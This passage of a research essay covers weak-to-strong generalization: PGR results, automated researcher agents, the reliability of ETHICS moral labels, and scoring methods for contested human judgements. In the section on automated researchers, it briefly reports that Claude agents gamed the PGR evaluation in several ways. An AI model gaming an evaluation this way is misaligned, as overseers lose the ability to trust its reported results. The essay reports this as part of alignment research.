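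The salience explanation has more direct support. The extra training on ChatGPT conversations raised PGR even though it contained no ratings and so could not have taught the student which replies annotators chose. It didn't close the gap, so other causes may also have contributed. The two explanations also overlap. If OpenAI's annotators followed particular instructions or had particular tastes, a student could not be expected to know them from pretraining and would learn them only as far as its supervisor passed them on. Blind judgements from other people on the pairs where the ceiling model and the student differed could settle whether the ceiling's extra knowledge was good judgement or merely familiarity with the annotators.

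### How automated researchers raised PGR to 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues used much smaller models and public data. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. They chose these models partly because of the substantial gap between them. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested the methods on held-out pairs from the same datasets and, to see whether the methods worked on unfamiliar data, on pairs from two reward-model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

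Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem. Each agent had its own workspace and a different vague suggestion about where to start, and the agents shared results and code. They had no access to the gold labels but could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents also gamed the evaluation in several ways, and the researchers recommend testing any method found this way on entirely new datasets.

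Many of the agents' methods used the strong model's own opinions to decide how far to trust the weak labels. One that reached a PGR of 0.78 works like this:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which reply in each pair is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model leans towards one reply.
2. It estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on pairs of that kind, based on the supervisor's confidence, the strength of the strong model's leaning and whether the two agree.
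3. It combines the weak label and the strong model's leaning into a new probability for each pair, relying more on the strong model where the supervisor seems unreliable.
4. It trains the student on the new probabilities, then uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats this once.

This is similar to Dawid and Skene's method for combining the ratings of several doctors, with the strong model as one of the raters. It can only work if the strong model's own ratings of replies already resemble the annotators' choices. The high PGR therefore suggests that the annotators' preferences were fairly salient to the model on these datasets. The pretraining data of newer base models may contain far more chatbot conversations than that of 2023 models, which could have much the same effect as the extra training Burns and colleagues gave their student models. Nobody has tested this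 directly, and the studies also differ in their data, models and methods.

### What the 0.97 does and does not measure

A PGR of 0.97 means that the student agreed with the gold labels almost as often as the ceiling did, a strong model trained on gold labels, even though the student's training data included no human choices. It doesn't show that either model judges replies better than the annotators do.

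In Le and colleagues' experiments, two 8-billion-parameter ceiling models trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels agreed with about 79% of its test labels. A student that matched that rate would still disagree with about one label in five. Some of those disagreements might be the student's errors, some might correct the annotators' errors, and some might be differences of taste. Where the student shared the annotators' weaknesses, both could prefer the worse reply.

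RM-Bench helps somewhat because some of its pairs include a reply with a deliberately inserted flaw, so the label is meant to record which reply is better, not just which one somebody liked. But some of these labels are wrong too, and the 0.97 comes from a test set that combines all four sources, so it doesn't measure how well the student did on those pairs alone.

Better evidence would come from comparing the model with individual annotators on a more reliable target, such as the majority vote of several other people. The Alpaca experiment came close, since one annotator labelled each training example and four labelled each test example. But even a majority can share a weakness. If most people like flattery, a model that predicts their choices well will favour flattering replies. Anthropic's later work with automated researchers used public benchmarks for such faults, on which flattery lowers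 the score even if people enjoy it.

### Whether the methods work elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, changing only their settings. The model had to judge whether a mathematics solution or a piece of code was correct. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code, where the untrained strong model's judgements were much poorer.

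These results are more informative than the 0.97 in one respect. A solution's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so high agreement with reliable labels means the student is usually right. The results show that the best method can bring out knowledge as well as match preferences, though less reliably on code.

The agents' work was less successful at production scale. Wen and colleagues applied the method that had reached 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat replies are. Performance on the held-out evaluation rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to improve the weak labels. This resembles Burns and colleagues' suspicion about ChatGPT's data, that a pretrained model does not clearly represent which reply the annotators would choose. But Wen and colleagues think they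 may have prompted the model in the wrong way. It had to answer with a single letter, A or B, and they did not try letting it reason first.

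## Moral and contested judgements as gold labels

Four of the 22 language tasks in the 2023 weak-to-strong study have moral judgements as gold labels. Counting a student's errors and corrections on these tasks requires a standard for what makes a moral answer right, and the same answer can be right by one plausible standard and wrong by another.

### How annotators labelled ETHICS

The four tasks come from ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 everyday scenarios. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, describe how they built it. (Collin Burns was later an author of the weak-to-strong study too.) For most of the collection, crowd workers wrote scenarios with labels, and other workers then labelled them again. The researchers kept only the items on which enough of these workers agreed. Burns and colleagues used four of the five parts:

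| Task | What annotators judged | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 |
| Deontology | whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 |
| Virtue | whether a person in the scenario shows a given character trait | 3 of 3 |
| Utilitarianism | which of two scenarios is more pleasant | majority of 7 |

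Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases, so they left out moral dilemmas and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. In one deontology example, a person who is asked to walk the dog could plausibly excuse themselves by saying that it had a walk half an hour ago, but not by saying that the neighbours don't walk their dog.

These agreement rules still let some disputed items through. If people in general split 60 to 40 on an excuse, at least four of five randomly chosen workers will agree about 42% of the time. In about a fifth of those cases, they will agree on the minority's answer. The rule for utilitarianism is weaker. If 60% of people share the writer's view of which scenario is more pleasant, a majority of seven workers will back the writer 71% of the time.

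The annotators were mostly not deciding what is morally right. In part of the justice task, "reasonable" meant that an impartial observer could see why an everyday person would make the claim. For utilitarianism, workers ranked the scenarios as a typical person from the US would. Labels like these record what ordinary people think or feel, so a large survey could show that some of the labels are wrong. A student could correct such a label by predicting ordinary opinion better than a handful of crowd workers did.

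### Criticism of the labels

The labels are harder to defend as moral truths. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that a moral benchmark needs a ground truth, so anyone who builds such a benchmark assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Its main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The answers show what people say they would prefer, but it doesn't follow that a car ought to act on those preferences.

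One could reply that if there are no moral facts, public opinion is the best standard available. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) accepts this but objects that researchers often present facts about opinion as facts about ethics. Some users of ETHICS avoid that mistake. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 ETHICS items to measure whether social pressure moves a model towards or away from the benchmark answer, and states that it does not treat the labels as objective moral truth. *JETHICS* (2025), which introduces a similar Japanese dataset, warns that a high score does not guarantee that a model is morally appropriate.

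*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) questions the labels even on their own terms. Academic philosophers relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three parts based on a moral theory, and disagreed with 19% of the utilitarianism labels. Given the sample size, the rate for the whole set could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. The philosophers consider their labels more expert than the crowd workers', which is a fair claim about moral theory. But labelling these items means judging which experience is more pleasant, and a philosopher has no obvious advantage in judging whether a typical American would rather be ill on a birthday or on a wedding day. The 19% is therefore good evidence that many of these labels are disputable, but weaker evidence that they are wrong.

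### Three datasets on which PGR could not be measured

EleutherAI trained its models on all four ETHICS tasks. On three of them, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 in ROC AUC, where 1 is perfect. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was therefore less than 0.001, so a change of 0.0001 in the student's score would have moved PGR by more than 10 percentage points.

A model with such a high score ranks nearly every item as the gold labels do, so it can correct almost none of their errors, however many there are.

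The supervisor did surprisingly well for a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1, a far larger OpenAI model, matched about 95% of ETHICS labels when prompted. Training on thousands of labelled examples explains some of the difference. The prepared data may also have contained a shortcut, such as a pattern in the wording that revealed the labels, but EleutherAI does not investigate this in its post.

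The 2023 results can't show whether the same thing happened to OpenAI's models. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their graphs with random numbers, so readers cannot tell which results come from ETHICS.

### Four standards for a correction

Here is an invented item in the style of the deontology task. A woman asks her son to crush his grandfather's tablets into his porridge. The son refuses because his grandfather has said he doesn't want to take them. Out of 100 people, 80 call this excuse unreasonable, and the gold label matches their answer. The student calls it reasonable.

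If the right answer is whatever most of the relevant people think, the student has made an error. Researchers can measure majority opinion, and it is close to what many ETHICS labels were meant to record. A label can still be wrong by this standard, because five crowd workers can misjudge what most people think.

The main objection is that majorities can be morally wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. They argue that moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can check, so averaging opinions does not bring anyone closer to one. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma, which a model trained on average opinion could learn. They were criticising Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral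 judgements, but they say many of their criticisms also apply to ETHICS.

Someone also has to decide whose judgements count. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers in India relabel short items from the commonsense part of ETHICS, and the workers' majority votes matched 93.9% of the original labels. The researchers suspect that many of the differences came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings, though some may be cultural.

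The verdict on the son's excuse could change if the standard is what the same annotators would say after learning the facts and reflecting on them. Suppose they learn that crushing some tablets releases a whole day's dose at once, and they hear from people whose families medicated them in secret. If 55 of the 100 then accept the excuse, the student has made a correction. This standard removes the effects of haste and ignorance but keeps the annotators' own values. Of the four standards, it is the closest to adjudication, the careful rechecking that researchers already use for factual labels.

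But reflection may not lead to one fixed answer. A nurse who has seen patients suffer without their medicine might shift the same 100 people's views in the other direction, so the result could depend on whom they hear from and in what order. Talat and colleagues hold that moral views form through continuing debate. If so, there may be no settled opinion for a student to predict.

A student's answer might also count as a correction if it fits the annotators' other judgements better than their label does. Suppose the annotators think it wrong to slip vitamins into the coffee of a colleague who has refused them, but fine to hide a child's medicine in jam. If the grandfather is more like the colleague, the label conflicts with their views and the student's answer corrects it, but if he is so confused that he is more like the child, the label fits their views and needs no correction.

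The advantage of this standard is that researchers can check for consistency without knowing the right answers. Burns and colleagues include it among the properties to look for in a student when gold labels are unavailable. Coherent answers can also come close to popular opinion. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together, to about 1,000 items from each of four ETHICS tasks. Labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched about 94% of the human labels on deontology and justice, and 82% on utilitarianism.

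But an inconsistency shows only that some judgement has to change, not which one. In a well-known pair of cases discussed by LaCroix and Luccioni, most people say they would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Anyone who thinks these answers conflict could give up either one. Others see no conflict, because pushing someone uses that person as a means to save the rest.

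The last standard is a moral truth that does not depend on what anyone thinks. Under this standard, nearly everyone can be wrong at once. Many Americans once accepted slavery, for example. If a model trained on labels from that time had rejected slavery, its answer would have been correct under this standard but an error under the majority standard.

There is no agreed way to find such truths, and philosophers dispute whether they exist. LaCroix and Luccioni explain that non-cognitivists think moral claims are neither true nor false, while error theorists think they are all false. Moral theories also disagree. A follower of Kant would probably object to deceiving a competent adult and accept the son's excuse. A utilitarian would weigh the grandfather's health against his distress and might reject the excuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, says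 that the field lacks broadly applicable data on which norms each moral theory endorses, so researchers build their own for every benchmark.

PGR is the same under all four standards.

### When people go on disagreeing

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) distinguishes disagreement on contested items from error. People can differ because the text is ambiguous or because more than one answer is acceptable. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement", since "disagreement" suggests the different views cannot all be right. Plank cites earlier research that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the items examined.

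Gold labels for contested judgements usually come from a majority vote. If people split 60 to 40, the majority's answer becomes the gold label, and a model that gives the other answer is marked wrong. With only a few annotators, the label may not match the majority view in the wider population. On a 60–40 question, at least three of five randomly chosen annotators will choose the minority's answer 32% of the time.

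The choice of scoring method can change PGR greatly. Suppose a test has 800 settled items, on which everyone agrees, and 200 contested items, on which people split 60 to 40. The supervisor is right on 600 of the settled items, the student on 700 and the ceiling on 720. On the contested items, the supervisor and student each match the majority answer 100 times. The ceiling, which was trained on majority labels, matches it 160 times. The supervisor assigns 80% probability to its answers on settled items and 60% on contested ones, while the student and ceiling always assign 95% to theirs.

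| How researchers score the test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer as the gold label | 700 | 800 | 880 | 0.56 |
| Contested items left out | 600 | 700 | 720 | 0.83 |
| Average agreement with one randomly chosen person | 700 | 800 | 832 | 0.76 |
| Distance from the full distribution of answers (lower is better) | 156.0 | 134.5 | 105.7 | 0.43 |
| "Indeterminate" as the gold label on contested items | 800 | 700 | 720 | 1.25 |

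With majority labels, the ceiling leads the student by 80 marks, 60 of which come from matching the majority on contested items. Matching the majority may be a useful skill for predicting opinion, but it isn't evidence of better moral judgement.

Leaving out contested items is a simple way to remove this advantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues did much the same when they built ETHICS. But PGR then measures performance only on settled questions, which may be where people least need a model's help. The filter also needs more than a few votes per item to work well. Plank adds that filtering wastes data and that models trained only on high-agreement items can perform worse.

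The other option is to score models against the range of human answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, notes that accuracy assumes a single gold label and that researchers are moving towards probabilistic measures. The simplest change is to measure how often a model would agree with a randomly chosen person. If people split 60–40 on an item, the majority's answer scores 0.6 and the minority's scores 0.4. The choice between them changes the score by 0.2, compared with 1 on a unanimous item, so the contested item counts only a fifth as much.

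A stricter method compares the model's probability with the share of people who gave each answer. In the table, the penalty for an item is the square of the difference. If 60% of people say "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% has no penalty. One that gives it 95% has a penalty of 0.12, and one that gives it 5% has a penalty of 0.30. The student's PGR falls to 0.43 because its probabilities are much too extreme on contested items, where the supervisor's were suitably moderate. The confidence loss that raised PGR so much in 2023 could also cause this overconfidence.

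*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses two related measures, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood, which penalise a model for departing from the full distribution of answers. It also cites a proof that the standard measure of calibration is not well defined when annotators really disagree. That measure compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, which assumes that each item has a single right answer.

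Matching the distribution is hard for current methods. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on real moral dilemmas. The models' judgements matched people's when people mostly agreed, but captured the range of opinion poorly when they didn't, and relied on a narrower set of values. Some researchers instead train models to predict each annotator separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models do worst on the annotators who disagree most with the others. Having less training data from an annotator did not significantly worsen the predictions. An average score across annotators could therefore hide a failure to learn the minority's views.

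The last row of the table shows what can go wrong when researchers add "indeterminate" as an answer without retraining the models. Any probability between 35% and 65% counts as "indeterminate" in that row, so the supervisor gains all 200 contested items and the other two models gain none. The student then scores 100 marks below the supervisor, and the ceiling scores 80 below. Dividing the first gap by the second gives a PGR of 1.25, which is above 1 only because the student is further behind. For a fair test, the ceiling has to train on "indeterminate" labels, and the supervisor has to be able to give that answer so that the student can learn it.

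Before choosing a scoring method, researchers need to know whether the annotators were trying to find one shared answer or giving their own. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework that separates the effects of item difficulty, annotator bias, passing circumstances and how well an item fits a particular annotator. It includes a diagnostic for whether shared or individual truth describes a task better. If the truth is shared, the gold error rate e is meaningful and PGR can be corrected for it. Otherwise, it is better to calculate PGR on the settled items and report separately how closely each model matches the range of opinion on the rest.

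All of these methods except the first require individual votes, or at least the vote counts. Many datasets include only the majority label, and Plank urges researchers to release every annotator's answer, even if only for a small part of the data.

### Confidence on political questions

A model's confidence can help find wrong labels on factual items, but there is much less reason to trust it on moral and political ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models were less certain about roughly 1,000 scenarios on which Reddit users had split almost evenly. The three models separated these scenarios from clear cases with an AUC of only 56–69%, where guessing gives 50%.

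Newer work with larger models found a similar weakness. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues mixed solutions to school arithmetic problems with political value claims, some typically liberal, others typically conservative. They tested methods that train or prompt a model without reliable labels for the task, using either no labels or only labels from a much easier task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims.

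None of the methods did this reliably. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in a method's scores came from arithmetic, giving the two subjects equal weight. A result of 50% means the method was about as confident on politics as on arithmetic. If its political scores were half as far from the middle as its arithmetic scores, the result would be 80%. Every method's result was below 60%, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

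One method went further and marked all the liberal answers as correct. It has the model label some examples, puts those labels into the prompt for the next round and repeats the process, so a slight initial leaning could grow with each round. The final labels would be confident and consistent, but the model would have learned a political position instead of which claims were true.

This seems to conflict with the good results of Alizadeh and colleagues, who used a similar method on ETHICS. The results probably differ because ETHICS excludes most questions that divide people, so a coherent set of answers is likely to match popular opinion. Political claims can form at least two coherent sets, and selecting only for coherence gives no basis for choosing the right one, if there is one. ETHICS may also have been in the models' pretraining data, because it has been public since 2020.

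A model's moral answers can also change for irrelevant reasons. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding emotional content could reverse up to 20% of judgements on the justice part of ETHICS, though more capable models were less susceptible. In *ProMoral-Bench*, GPT-4.1's agreement with ETHICS labels ranged from 89% to 96%, depending on which of nine prompting methods was used.

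A student's confident disagreement with the annotators on a value question is therefore weak evidence that it has corrected them. The evidence would be somewhat stronger if the student gave the same answer when researchers reworded the item, and if annotators came to accept that answer after hearing good arguments on both sides.

Canavan and colleagues did not test any weak-to-strong methods, and they admit that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic. Some of the methods they tested learned to tell the two subjects apart. But they point out that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the techniques they tested. A student trained that way could assign high confidence to a political claim about which its supervisor was rightly uncertain.
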